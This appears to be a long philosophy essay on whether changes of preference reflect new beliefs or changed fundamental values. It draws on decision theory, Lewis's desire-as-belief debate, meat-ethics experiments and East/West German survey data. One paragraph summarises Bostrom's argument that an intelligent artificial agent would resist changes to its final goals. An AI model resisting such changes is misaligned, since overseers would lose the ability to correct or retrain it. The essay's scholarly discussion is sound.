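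This is evidence that something changed in the mothers, but not necessarily their fundamental values. A woman who always wanted the people she loved to be safe now has a helpless baby, and she may rate security higher simply because there is more to protect. If so, her rating should fall again once the child is old enough to look after himself. A shift towards tradition is harder to explain this way, though she may only have found that grandparents and family customs are useful when she has a baby. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from a rating of how important security is to someone. It would help to ask her what she wants security for, and whether she would still want it if the baby were in no danger.

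In a 2016 German survey, about a fifth of parents regretted their choice. Some may have kept their old values and found that parenthood did not suit them. Others may love their children and still wish they had lived differently. They would have gained a new end without giving up the ones it displaced.

### When to welcome a change of mind

A person planning her life can often expect to change her mind without knowing in which direction. Whether she should welcome this depends on whether the change will come from learning something or from a shift in her fundamental values.

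The statistician I. J. Good explained why she should welcome learning. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), he proved that free information never lowers a person's expected utility, as judged by their present credences and utilities. In the earlier yellow box example, looking first raised expected utility from 7 to 7.2. Information can matter more than that. Suppose a woman would like a child if her employer lets her work part-time, and would rather not have one otherwise. Her credence that the employer will agree is 0.5.

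| | Employer agrees | Employer refuses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Remain childless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she has to decide now, she will have a child, with an expected utility of 2. If she asks first, she will have a child when the answer is yes and remain childless when it is no, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The general reason is simple. Whatever answer she gets, she can still do what she would have done without asking, and for some answers she may be able to do better. In symbols, if e stands for a possible answer and a for an act, then

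the sum over e of P(e) × [the highest EU(a | e)] ≥ the highest EU(a).

In the example, the left-hand side is 5 and the right-hand side is 2. If no answer would change her decision, the two sides are equal, and she neither gains nor loses by asking.

The theorem assumes that asking is free, takes no time and causes her no worry. Asking must also not affect the facts or take away any of her options, as it would if her employer reacted to the question by giving her a worse job. She must revise her credences by conditioning on the answer, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility by the utilities she has now. She must also be sure beforehand that she will choose this way.

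The last assumption fails if her ends change. Suppose she can find out the employer's policy only by spending a month working with the company's directors, and she is certain that this would leave her with no wish for a child under any conditions. She would then remain childless whatever the policy was. By her present utilities, the month has an expected utility of 0, compared with 2 if she decides now. She should not spend the month there, even though the information is free and her later self would be content.

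In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who guards against such a change. He will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that the man she made the promise to no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

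He would be foolish to bind himself if he expected to change his mind only because he had learned something. Suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 to him if it helps the peasants and −10 if it ruins them, and that keeping it is worth 0. He thinks there is a 0.5 chance that his ideals will fade although the gift would help, a 0.1 chance that he will discover that it would ruin the peasants, perhaps by leaving them with debts they could not pay, and a 0.4 chance that nothing will change. If he stays free, he will give the land away only in the last case, so his expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If he binds himself completely, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. But if the first two chances were swapped, binding himself would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, while staying free would still be worth 4, so he should stay free.

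He could do better than either by asking his wife to consent only if he brings her facts that would have persuaded him as a young man. On the original figures, this has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The exception lets him respond to new information while protecting his ideals. It works only if his wife can tell whether he has learned new facts or his values have changed. If he has come to love comfort by middle age, he will have a strong motive to tell her that he changed his mind because of something he learned about agriculture.

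Other people need not admire what the nobleman does. Pettigrew discusses a similar case in which Fernando's pension scheme invites him to commit a tenth of his pension irrevocably to charity. Fernando wants to do so now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If only his present utilities count, he should sign. On Pettigrew's approach, he must also give some weight to his retired self, whose money it will be, just as the nobleman arguably should give some weight to his middle-aged self.

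The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to resist changes to its final goals, because keeping its present goals makes them more likely to be achieved. He allows that an agent might still change its final goals if others could inspect them and would cooperate only with an agent that had different ones. It might also have a final goal about what its own goals should be, rather as Giang does, or discard a goal about very unlikely situations to save storage space. Bostrom's argument is about what an agent has reason to do given its present goals, so it doesn't show that those goals can't change.

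A prospective parent has a harder time than the nobleman deciding what to protect. Suppose a woman who loves her work makes her sister promise to push her back to the office within a year of the birth, whatever she says by then. When the year is up, she says the work matters less than she used to think. She may have learned she was only working for praise, which she no longer needs. Or she may have valued the work for itself and stopped. Her sister was supposed to give way in the first case and insist in the second, but the woman would probably use the same words in both, and she might not know herself which was true.

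## Giving up meat: new facts, new values or moral discovery

People who change their minds about a moral question often say they have learned something, even when they can't name a new fact. Ammann's example is Anna, who becomes a vegetarian after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals. She could have arrived at this diet in at least three ways.

In the first case, Anna has always thought it wrong to make animals suffer for a tastier meal, but she believes that pigs live in muddy fields. Then she sees footage of a factory farm and stops buying bacon. In the second, she already knows about factory farms and has never been bothered by them. She spends a summer looking after a neighbour's pigs, grows fond of them, and comes to care what happens to pigs in general. In the third, she also knows about the farms, and she has never been fond of a pig. She reads an argument that suffering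 is bad whoever undergoes it, finds no flaw in it, and concludes that pigs mattered all along.

The Anna who saw the footage is like the woman who found the yellow box empty, and the fixed-ends view easily explains her change. The Anna who looked after the pigs is more like the woman who stopped liking chocolate, because she cares about something new although her beliefs about farming are the same. The Anna who read the argument is harder to classify, because she thinks she has discovered something but would describe every farm exactly as she did before.

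The three Annas also look back on their pasts differently. The one who saw the footage wishes someone had told her sooner. The one who grew fond of pigs doesn't have to think she made a mistake, just as a man who comes to love opera doesn't have to think his earlier indifference was a mistake. The one who read the argument thinks she did wrong for years, and would still be doing wrong if she had never read it.

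### Sen's test

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic for a person if no conceivable change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and non-basic otherwise. In his example, someone says that a rise in national income makes a country's economic situation better. If he takes this back when asked about a case where the poor became poorer and the rich a lot richer, his judgement was non-basic, and we can look for a further judgement behind it.

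Suppose Anna says that eating pork is wrong, and we ask her about pork grown from cells in a vat, with no pig involved. If she doesn't object to it, her judgement was non-basic, and perhaps she really objects to making animals suffer for the pleasure of eating them. We can then test that judgement too, for instance by asking whether she would still object if one pig's suffering somehow spared a thousand others.

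Sen pointed out that this procedure can show that a judgement is non-basic, but that "no value judgment is demonstrably basic". Anna may assure us that no fact could change her mind, but she has not considered every possible fact. However many imaginary cases she has considered, the next might change her mind.

The economist Lionel Robbins had written that people who disagree about ends can only fight it out, and gave the morality of charging interest as an example. Sen asked how Robbins could know that both sides' judgements about interest were basic. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, concludes that in any important dispute about values it is risky to assume that the facts are irrelevant. If Anna's brother calls her sentimental, their ultimate values may seem to clash, but he may turn out to think that pigs hardly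 feel pain.

The limit of the test affects both sides of the argument about fixed ends. A defender can't show that opposition to needless suffering is Anna's unchanging foundation, nor can an opponent show that she once held a basic judgement that animals don't count, since some fact she never came across might have overturned that judgement. But such a fact can't explain why she changed. We can say which fact changed the view of the Anna who saw the footage, but we would still have to find one that explains the change in the other two.

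The test must also allow for judgements that a person keeps but does not act on. Sen distinguished judgements that settle what to choose from those that other reasons can outweigh. If Anna eats her grandmother's lamb stew to avoid hurting her feelings, she may still think it bad that the lamb died.

A non-basic judgement also doesn't have to be derived, as the example of the poisoned chocolates showed. Anna may want the neighbour's pigs to do well for their own sake and still lose all concern for them if she learned they were clockwork.

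### What the argument could have taught her

Moral realists hold that there is a fact about whether a pig's suffering matters. In their view, the Anna who read the argument was wrong about this fact and has now learned it. Expressivists hold that calling a thing good expresses approval of it. They would say that she has come to care about pigs, as the Anna who looked after them did, and that "discovery" is just what she calls this change.

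Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe moral learning in a way that makes this dispute more precise. They treat a possible world as a pair, with one part settling all the physical facts and the other settling what is good or what people ought to do. Even if the physical facts determine the moral ones, someone who doesn't know the correct moral theory can regard several combinations as possible.

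Suppose Anna enjoys pork more than beans by 2, and that if pigs matter, eating one is a wrong that counts 10 against it.

| | Pigs matter | Pigs don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Eat pork | −8 | 2 |
| Eat beans | 0 | 0 |

Before she reads the argument, her credence that pigs matter is 0.1. Eating pork has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 2 = 1, so she eats it. The argument raises her credence to 0.4, and the expected utility of pork falls to 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × 2 = −2. She now eats beans, although no number in the table has changed.

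If a possible world contains only physical facts, Anna fails Bradley's condition for unchanged fundamental preferences. She used to prefer the world in which she eats pork to the one in which she eats beans, and now she has the opposite preference, though her beliefs about what each world contains haven't changed. If a world also contains moral facts, she meets the condition, because she ranks the four cells of the table as before. So whether her fundamental values have changed depends on whether moral claims are things a person can learn, which realists and expressivists disagree about.

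The table is also based on the assumption that Anna minds eating pigs if they matter morally. A defender of fixed fundamental values can say that she always wanted to do what is right, while an opponent can reply that she needed no such desire because rational people come to want what they believe to be good.

### Desires as beliefs about the good

In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis defended the Humean thesis that people are moved entirely by desire. He considered an objection in which a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy, and you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replied that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moves you without any enthusiasm.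 Likewise, an Anna who adores bacon and finds pigs repellent may have a cold desire to leave them alone.

An opponent of Hume can accept this and ask where the cold desire comes from. One answer is that it simply matches a belief about what is good. Lewis wrote this as

V(A) = C(Å),

where V(A) is how strongly a rational person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(Å) is her credence that A would be good. If this is right, an argument that raises Anna's credence that it would be good to spare pigs from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise her desire to spare them by the same amount. She would be updating rationally, and her new desire need not be a means to anything.

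Lewis argued that the equation contradicts decision theory. He gave a fairly complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996. Let A be the claim that Anna's canteen will stop serving meat. The equation is supposed to hold for every rational state of mind, so it must still hold after she learns that A is true. Lewis also assumed that merely learning that A is true does not change how desirable it is. Together these imply that

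C(Å | A) = C(Å).

This means Anna must treat whether the canteen will stop serving meat as irrelevant to whether that would be good. But she may not be able to keep doing so. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the canteen will stop and 0.5 to the claim that stopping would be good, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a credence of 0.25. A friend who is never wrong tells her that at least one of the claims is true. She rules out the combination in which both are false, and her credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. Her credence that the change would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that it happens is still 1/2, so the equation no longer holds. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the equation than the standard rule for learning.

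Critics have questioned nearly every part of Lewis's argument. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. Lewis used Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of a proposition depends on how welcome it would be as news. Once Anna knows that the canteen has stopped serving meat, it is no longer news, so its desirability becomes neutral. Bradley and List argue that the assumption fails in just the cases where Lewis needs it. Suppose the canteen's managers think hard about ethics, so that their decision to drop meat would be evidence that doing so is good. It would be unsurprising if Anna valued the change more after hearing of their decision. If she instead treats the moral question as independent of the physical facts, and learns only physical facts, no contradiction arises.

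In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) try to avoid Lewis's proof by reconsidering the meaning of "good". Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the speaker's state of mind. If it means something like "I approve of A", the proposition changes with the speaker's attitudes, and his proof no longer applies. This reply creates a problem for Anna if she thinks she made a discovery. At twenty she said that eating pork was fine, and at thirty she says that it isn't. If she was reporting her own approval each time, both statements were true and she had no mistake to discover. Hájek and Pettit consider a similar worry about disagreement between people. They reply that, if our minds work alike, a difference in approval suggests that something has gone wrong with at least one of us. Anna could say the same about her younger self, but the older Anna might be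 the one who has gone wrong.

A simpler objection to Lewis's equation is that some things are better than others. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, with a credence of perhaps 0.95. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, but no credence can be 1.9. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person's desire for something should equal its expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this. If Anna has a credence of 0.2 that sparing a pig is good to degree 10, and 0.8 that it has no value, she should desire it to degree 2. If the argument raises the first credence to 0.8, she should desire it to degree 8.

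It is still unclear whether any exact equation of this kind can be defended. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that measuring desire by what an outcome would cause, as some philosophers had suggested, offers no easy way around Lewis's argument. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's proposal and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. Stefánsson and Bradley find it consistent with decision theory, provided that the contents of claims about value are not fixed.

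Anna's case needs only a looser claim than an exact equation, namely that someone who becomes convinced that pigs matter is less than fully rational if she does not begin to care about them at all. As Stefánsson and Bradley note, many Humeans would accept a claim like this, because it implies that certain combinations of belief and desire are irrational but not that beliefs are desires. Putnam quotes Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that boredom, apathy or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge to be good. This shows that desires don't follow automatically from such judgements, but it doesn't refute the looser claim, since we don't usually regard apathy and despair as fully rational. If the looser claim is true, Anna can rationally gain a new end that doesn't serve an old one, and the fixed-ends view is false.

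### Doing what is right, whatever that is

Lewis's second paper discusses another theory, which he called Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = C(G | A).

Here G is the claim that something objectively good happens. A rational person wants A to the extent that A would make her expect something good. Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis did not try to refute this theory. He thought it was the wrong way to oppose Hume, because it gives all rational people the same ultimate end. He made the same complaint about Huw Price's proposal, which matched the desire for A to the credence that A is good given that A is true. Campbell thinks Lewis's original equation also survives if each person's own standard of the good can replace G.

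All this favors the fixed-ends view. If Anna's one standard has always been to do what is right, whatever that is, then reading the argument changed only her credences about what meets it. She used to think eating pork was permissible and now she thinks it isn't, so she has changed her means, just as the woman with the yellow box did.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith objected to explaining changes of moral motivation in this way. He imagined someone who plans to vote for a libertarian party until an argument persuades him that he should vote for the social democrats. The argument changes his fundamental values, not just his view of which party would serve them. If he is good and strong-willed, he will now want to vote for the social democrats. Smith saw two possible explanations. Either a moral judgement itself produces a matching motive in a rational person,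 or the voter already wanted to do what is right and derived his new motive from that desire.

Smith thought the second explanation misdescribed good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children and friends. Someone who cared about these only because it was right to do so would have what he called a moral fetish. If the second explanation were true of Anna, she would avoid pork because she wanted to act rightly, and the pig's suffering would matter to her only because it made eating pork wrong.

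We can test whether this is true of Anna by imagining that her moral beliefs change back. Suppose a philosopher convinces her for a week that pigs don't matter. If she cared only about doing what's right, she should order bacon as readily as the woman would take a refilled yellow box. If she still can't bear to think of the pig in its crate, she cares about the pig as well. Smith's objection is that a good person would also care about the pig, and many vegetarians probably do.

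Several philosophers have defended the desire to do what is right. Hallvard Lillehammer described a father who learns that his son is a murderer. Everything he loves gives him a reason not to go to the police, but he goes because he thinks it is right, and we don't despise him for it. A concern for rightness also helps when people are unsure. If Anna can't tell whether fish matter, she has no settled concern for fish to act on, but she may stop eating them and read more about them because she wants to get the question right. Her behavior here is better evidence for a desire to do what is right than her conversion, which we could explain without that desire.

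Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued that the desire to be moral can lead a person to care about particular things for their own sake. James Dreier suggested that a good person may want whatever desires it is right to have. On these accounts, Anna might give up pork because she thinks eating it is wrong, and only then come to care about pigs. Her desire to do right would explain how the change began, but it would not be her reason for caring about pigs, just as respect for Harriet's judgement was not Garry's reason for loving poems.

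These replies show that a desire to do what is right can be an ordinary and admirable motive. They don't support the claim that this desire is Anna's only end, because in the most attractive versions of the replies she acquires a new end. And if we had to attribute the desire to everyone who changes a moral view, it would explain as little as pleasure did for Garry, since a man who becomes convinced that the strong should rule the weak would have the same fixed end as Anna.

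### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Experiments can test whether moral arguments change behaviour at all. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and held a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the lesson.

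In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the researchers gave 730 students an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, followed by a discussion. Half the students also saw a video with footage of factory farms. This time the researchers had receipts for 113 of the students, which they compared with receipts for 226 students who had not had the lesson.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
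|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% after the lesson, 29% in the charity group | 54% after the lesson, 37% before |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, students taught about meat | 52% before, 45% after | 51% before, 42% after |
| The same purchases, comparison students | 52% before, 52% after | no change |

The effect is modest, but it was measured by what students bought, whereas much earlier research relied on what people said they ate. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that the researchers saw no sign of students returning to meat in the two months for which they had data.

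The study could not establish which part of the teaching had changed students' opinions. Rachels argued that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that meat production causes a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason. A student who already accepted the principle might have learned only about the farms, like the Anna who saw the footage. Another might have known about the farms and been persuaded that a pig's pain counts. A third might have been moved by a classmate's distress. In the follow-up, students who saw the video were no more likely than the others to call factory-farmed meat unethical, so they evidently did not need to see the animals to change their opinions. But Rachels also described conditions on farms, so all the students received some facts along with the argument.

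A different experiment shows how little we can infer about values from purchases. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and health. They reported in 2023 that the talk had reduced meat purchases by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal after three years. These students cut down by roughly as much as those who had studied animal ethics, although nobody had asked them to think differently about animals.

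We could find out what had changed by applying Sen's test in the canteen. If the canteen began to sell pork from pigs that had lived well and died without pain, students who objected only to suffering on factory farms should start buying it, but those who had concluded that people may not kill pigs for food should still refuse. If the canteen sold meat with no effect on the climate, some of the economists' students should start eating meat again, but the change should make no difference to students persuaded by Rachels.

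### Wanting to eat an animal

Beliefs about animals can influence whether people eat them, and *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), by the psychologist Brock Bastian and his colleagues, found that the influence also runs the other way. The researchers asked 71 students to rate 32 animals, and the students credited the animals they considered edible with less of a mind. This could mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so the researchers also ran two experiments. In one, 66 meat eaters credited a cow or a sheep with less of a mind when reminded that it would be killed for food than when it was described as living on a farm. In the other, 128 meat eaters expected to taste either meat or fruit. Those expecting meat credited the animal with less of a mind, and doing so made them less uncomfortable.

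Conditioning does not permit this. Suppose someone's credence that cows feel fear is 0.8, and a coin toss decides whether she will be served beef or an apple. She has a 0.5 chance of getting beef whether or not cows feel fear. Once she learns that it will be beef, her credence should therefore be

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

as it was before. If it drops to 0.7, her appetite or her discomfort has changed her belief, because the coin told her nothing about cows.

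An experiment by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues suggests that appetite may not be the whole explanation. They told people about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, and those who learned that the local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering, though none of them expected to eat one. Perhaps classifying an animal as food is enough to make people think less about its mind. This would be a different mistake from wishful thinking, but still a mistake, since the fact that some people eat an animal is no evidence about what it feels.

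Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan found a similar failure in how people use evidence they already have. They told people that an animal was intelligent and asked how much moral consideration it deserved. The information led people to give more consideration to tapirs and an imaginary alien species, but made little difference for pigs. The participants seemed to accept that intelligence matters morally, but to stop applying this principle when it would have affected what they ate.

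This makes the histories of Anna's conversion harder to tell apart. Suppose she gives up pork on her doctor's advice because of her cholesterol. Since she no longer needs to excuse what she eats, she begins to notice how clever pigs are, and a year later she tells her friends she became a vegetarian because of what she learned about pigs. She sincerely describes a change of means in response to information, but her diet changed before her beliefs did. Sen's test would not reveal this, because Anna would truthfully say that she would eat pork if pigs felt nothing.

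The factual belief that is supposed to explain a person's new preference may itself result from what she wants, and she is unlikely to know when it does. Someone who holds that fundamental values stay fixed can set such cases aside as irrational, but then the view applies to fewer real changes of preference than it seemed to.

Anna's new belief about pigs could still be correct. Her old diet gave her a motive to underestimate them, and losing that motive may have let her see evidence that was already available. In that case, the change in her diet came first and made a real discovery possible. But she may now overestimate pigs, since a vegetarian has her own reasons for wanting them to be clever. The experiments show that people's wishes affect how much mind they attribute to a cow, but they didn't measure the cow's actual mental capacities.

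We would learn more about her if the doctor changed his mind and told her to eat meat again. If her opinion of pigs fell within a month, without new evidence, it had probably depended on her diet from the start. If she still believed pigs were clever and frightened, and ate them with regret, her belief no longer depended on her diet.

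## East and West Germany: changed beliefs or changed values

We made up Anna's history, so we can stipulate whether her beliefs or her values changed first. With real people, we usually have to infer this from what they do and say. Germany is a large-scale example. Its two parts lived under different political systems for 45 years, and after they reunited in 1990, East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did. East Germans may have come to value state provision for itself, or they may have wanted the same things as West Germans but had different beliefs about how to get them.

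The economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated Germany's division as something close to an experiment. Comparing countries can't easily show whether living with a generous welfare state makes people favour one, because people who already favour one tend to vote for it. In Germany, they argued, the border depended on the Allies and the positions of their armies, not on the inhabitants' opinions. Both parts had the same political system before 1945 and again after 1990. Their incomes were also similar before the division, averaging 1,169 marks a head in 1936 in the regions that became East Germany and 1,200 in those that became West Germany. West Germans could therefore serve as a control group, whose opinions suggest what East Germans would have thought without communism.

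### Who should provide?

The German Socio-Economic Panel surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations, with answers ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted people as favouring state provision if they answered "only the state" or "mostly the state". They classed anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as East German, even if they had since moved.

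| Percentage favouring state provision | West 1997 | East 1997 | West 2002 | East 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the unemployed | 63.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| For the sick | 34.5 | 52.8 | 40.0 | 51.8 |
| For families | 32.8 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| For the old | 38.5 | 56.1 | 36.7 | 48.5 |
| For people needing care | 40.8 | 56.4 | 44.3 | 53.0 |

The gap was 16 to 18 percentage points in 1997 and 9 to 14 in 2002. Among people of similar age, education, income and occupation, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found a gap of 14.5 to 17 points in 1997, which shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points over the next five years. If it kept shrinking at a constant rate, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. The published version, *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007), likewise predicted that convergence would take one to two generations.

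The gap between East and West can shrink without East Germans changing their minds. Support for provision for the sick fell by only 1 point in the East but rose by 5.5 points in the West. For provision for the old, most of the change was in the East. The population was also changing as older people died and younger ones reached adulthood, so Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the analysis with only those who had answered in both years. They estimated that about two-thirds of the convergence came from individuals changing their opinions and a third from the changing population.

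The convergence then slowed. In 2017, 48 per cent of East Germans and 35 per cent of West Germans favoured state provision for families, almost the same gap as in 2002. On provision for the unemployed, the gap narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 among people who answered in all three survey years. On provision for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points after allowing for people's circumstances. It was closing by about 0.1 points a year, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to disappear.

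Some of the difference has passed to people who never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from East Germany were more likely to favour state provision for families and the old. Whether they were born in the East themselves made no detectable difference. If they value state provision for itself, they may never have held another view, so their case is evidence of how people acquire values but not of whether values change. The people who changed their answers between 1997 and 2002 are better evidence on that question.

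### Differences older than the border

The border was less arbitrary than it looks. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann point out in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020) that the Allies agreed on it in September 1944 and that it followed the boundaries of existing states and provinces almost exactly. Western troops had advanced well beyond it by May 1945, but they handed that territory over to the Soviets. The border therefore separated regions that already had different histories.

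Those regions also had different politics. In the 1925 census, blue-collar workers made up 35.6 per cent of the labour force in the average western county and 11.8 points more in the average eastern one. In the election of December 1924, the Communists won about 5 per cent of the vote in the future West and nearly 10 per cent in the future East. The left-wing parties together won 25.4 per cent in the West and 40.6 per cent in the East. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had used the 1898 election and concluded that the West had, if anything, favoured state intervention more. The 1924 results are a better guide to opinion just before the division, and they suggest that some of the later gap already existed.

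Migration probably widened the gap between East and West Germans' views on the role of the state. About a fifth of East Germans moved to the West before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961. They were better educated than local West Germans and more likely to be self-employed, and in surveys decades later they wanted the state to do less. Suppose that half of all East Germans favoured state provision in 1945, but only 30 per cent of those who later left did. Then 55 per cent of those who stayed favoured it, since (50 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8 = 55. Their departure would have raised support in the East by 5 points without anyone changing their mind.

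Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated this objection. They replied that if migration explained the whole gap, each person's opinion should have stayed the same after reunification, but many East Germans changed theirs. This is a good argument against migration being the whole explanation, but it leaves open how much of the gap migration explains. The part that people did not close after 2002 might be the part that communism did not cause.

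They also found that the gap was much larger among older people. East Germans born after 1975 were 3 to 11 points more likely to favour state provision than West Germans of the same age, while for those born in 1930 or earlier the gap was 21 to 49 points. We would expect this if each year under communism had some effect. But the oldest group were already adults before 1961, when people could still choose to leave, so migration may have sorted them by opinion more than it sorted people who were children then.

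Becker and colleagues seem right to conclude that communism certainly had some effect on political preferences, and that studies which simply compare East and West probably overestimate it. But even if we knew the exact size of the effect, we would not know whether communism had changed what people valued or only what they believed.

### Interests, beliefs and what is left

East Germans may have favoured state provision because they gained more from it. In the late 1990s their incomes were about 80 per cent of the western level, and unemployment in the East was roughly twice as high. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for each household's income, its chance of receiving benefits, and its income growth in the following years, but the gap in support between East and West changed little. When they allowed for payments to whole regions, the gap shrank by about a quarter on average. A well-paid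 engineer in Leipzig may receive no benefits herself, for example, but taxpayers in Munich help to pay for her city's roads and schools.

The remaining three-quarters might come from different beliefs about why people succeed. In the United States, people who think success is a matter of luck are more likely to favour redistribution. But only 31 per cent of East Germans agreed that luck largely determines what people achieve, compared with 40 per cent of West Germans. If this belief were all that mattered, East Germans would have wanted less from the state than West Germans did.

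East Germans were more likely to believe that social conditions determine the possibilities in their lives, but this belief explains little of the gap. In the East, 72 per cent agreed with it, compared with 60 per cent in the West. People who agreed were only about 3 percentage points more likely to favour state provision than otherwise similar people who disagreed. The 12-point difference in agreement can therefore account for only about 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 points of the gap. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln included this belief in their analysis, the gap hardly changed.

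They say they were looking for the effect of communism on "intrinsic preferences", but these may not be fundamental. The two statements about luck and social conditions are crude measures of belief. As they acknowledge, someone might take "social conditions" to mean family connections or much broader forces in society. More importantly, neither statement is about whether state provision works better than the alternatives. An East German woman who grew up without private pensions may think that private funds often fail. If she wants the state to provide pensions only because she wants to be secure in old age, her preference is derived. A West German who also wants that security might prefer a private fund because he trusts it.

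Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln come close to this explanation. They allow that some East German policies may have worked better than West German ones, but argue that West Germans should then want those policies too, unless the two groups have different information. After 45 years apart, the two groups very probably did have different information, since each had long experience of its own system and knew the other mostly from television, relatives and propaganda.

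In 1997, East Germans who had protested against the regime in 1989 and 1990 were significantly more likely than West Germans to support state provision in four of the five situations. So their support can't simply have been loyalty to the old government. They may have hated the secret police and still valued a society that looks after its members. They may also have concluded from experience that state nurseries and pensions were the part of the system that worked.

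Changes in opinion after reunification don't settle the matter either. East Germans might have moved towards western opinions in the 1990s as they learned how private insurance works, and stopped when they had nothing more to learn. The remaining gap would then reflect a difference in values. Or they might have learned from mass unemployment after 1990 that markets are dangerous, a new belief that West Germans had less reason to form. Interviewers first asked the question in 1997, so we can't separate what people had learned under communism from what they learned in the seven years after it.

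About 7 per cent of the East Germans in the sample had moved to the West. They too favoured state provision more than West Germans did, but by less than half as much as those who had stayed in the East. Living among West Germans may have changed their beliefs or their values, or they may have favoured state provision less before they left. Their answers did not move closer to those of West Germans between 1997 and 2002.

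### Two donors

The same difficulty arises with individuals, even when we know every choice they make. Suppose that Ruth and Sofia both give money to a local hospice, and each values what her gift achieves at 4. Each also has a credence of 0.2 that a project to develop a vaccine will succeed, and values its success at 10. If we assume for simplicity that each woman's gift would decide whether the project goes ahead, supporting it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A year later, both give to the vaccine project instead.

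| | Credence in success | Value of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both donors, before | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Ruth, after | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Sofia, after | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |

Ruth has read the results of a promising trial, and her credence has tripled. Sofia has come to care three times as much about the children who would be saved, without learning anything new about the vaccine or the disease. Only Sofia's ends have changed, but each woman will now choose the vaccine over any cause worth less than 6 to her, so their donations don't show us whose ends have changed. For the same reason, an East German who has come to value state pensions more could give the same answers as one who has come to trust them more.

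We can use bets to tell the donors apart. Suppose we offer each donor a ticket that pays £100 if the vaccine works. The ticket has no effect on whether the vaccine works, so how much a donor cares about the children should make no difference to what she will pay. If each pound is always worth the same to them, Ruth will pay up to £60 and Sofia up to £20. We can infer their credences from these prices, then use their choice of causes to work out how much they value success.

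The method fails if money is worth more to someone when the vaccine works. Suppose Sofia would spend her winnings on distributing the vaccine, so each pound is worth six times as much to her if it works. She buys a ticket for £60. If the vaccine works, she gains £40, which is worth 6 × 40 = 240 to her. If it fails, she loses £60, which is worth 60 to her. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 240 = 48 and her expected loss is 0.8 × 60 = 48, so £60 is the most she will pay. Her betting now matches Ruth's, as her giving already did.

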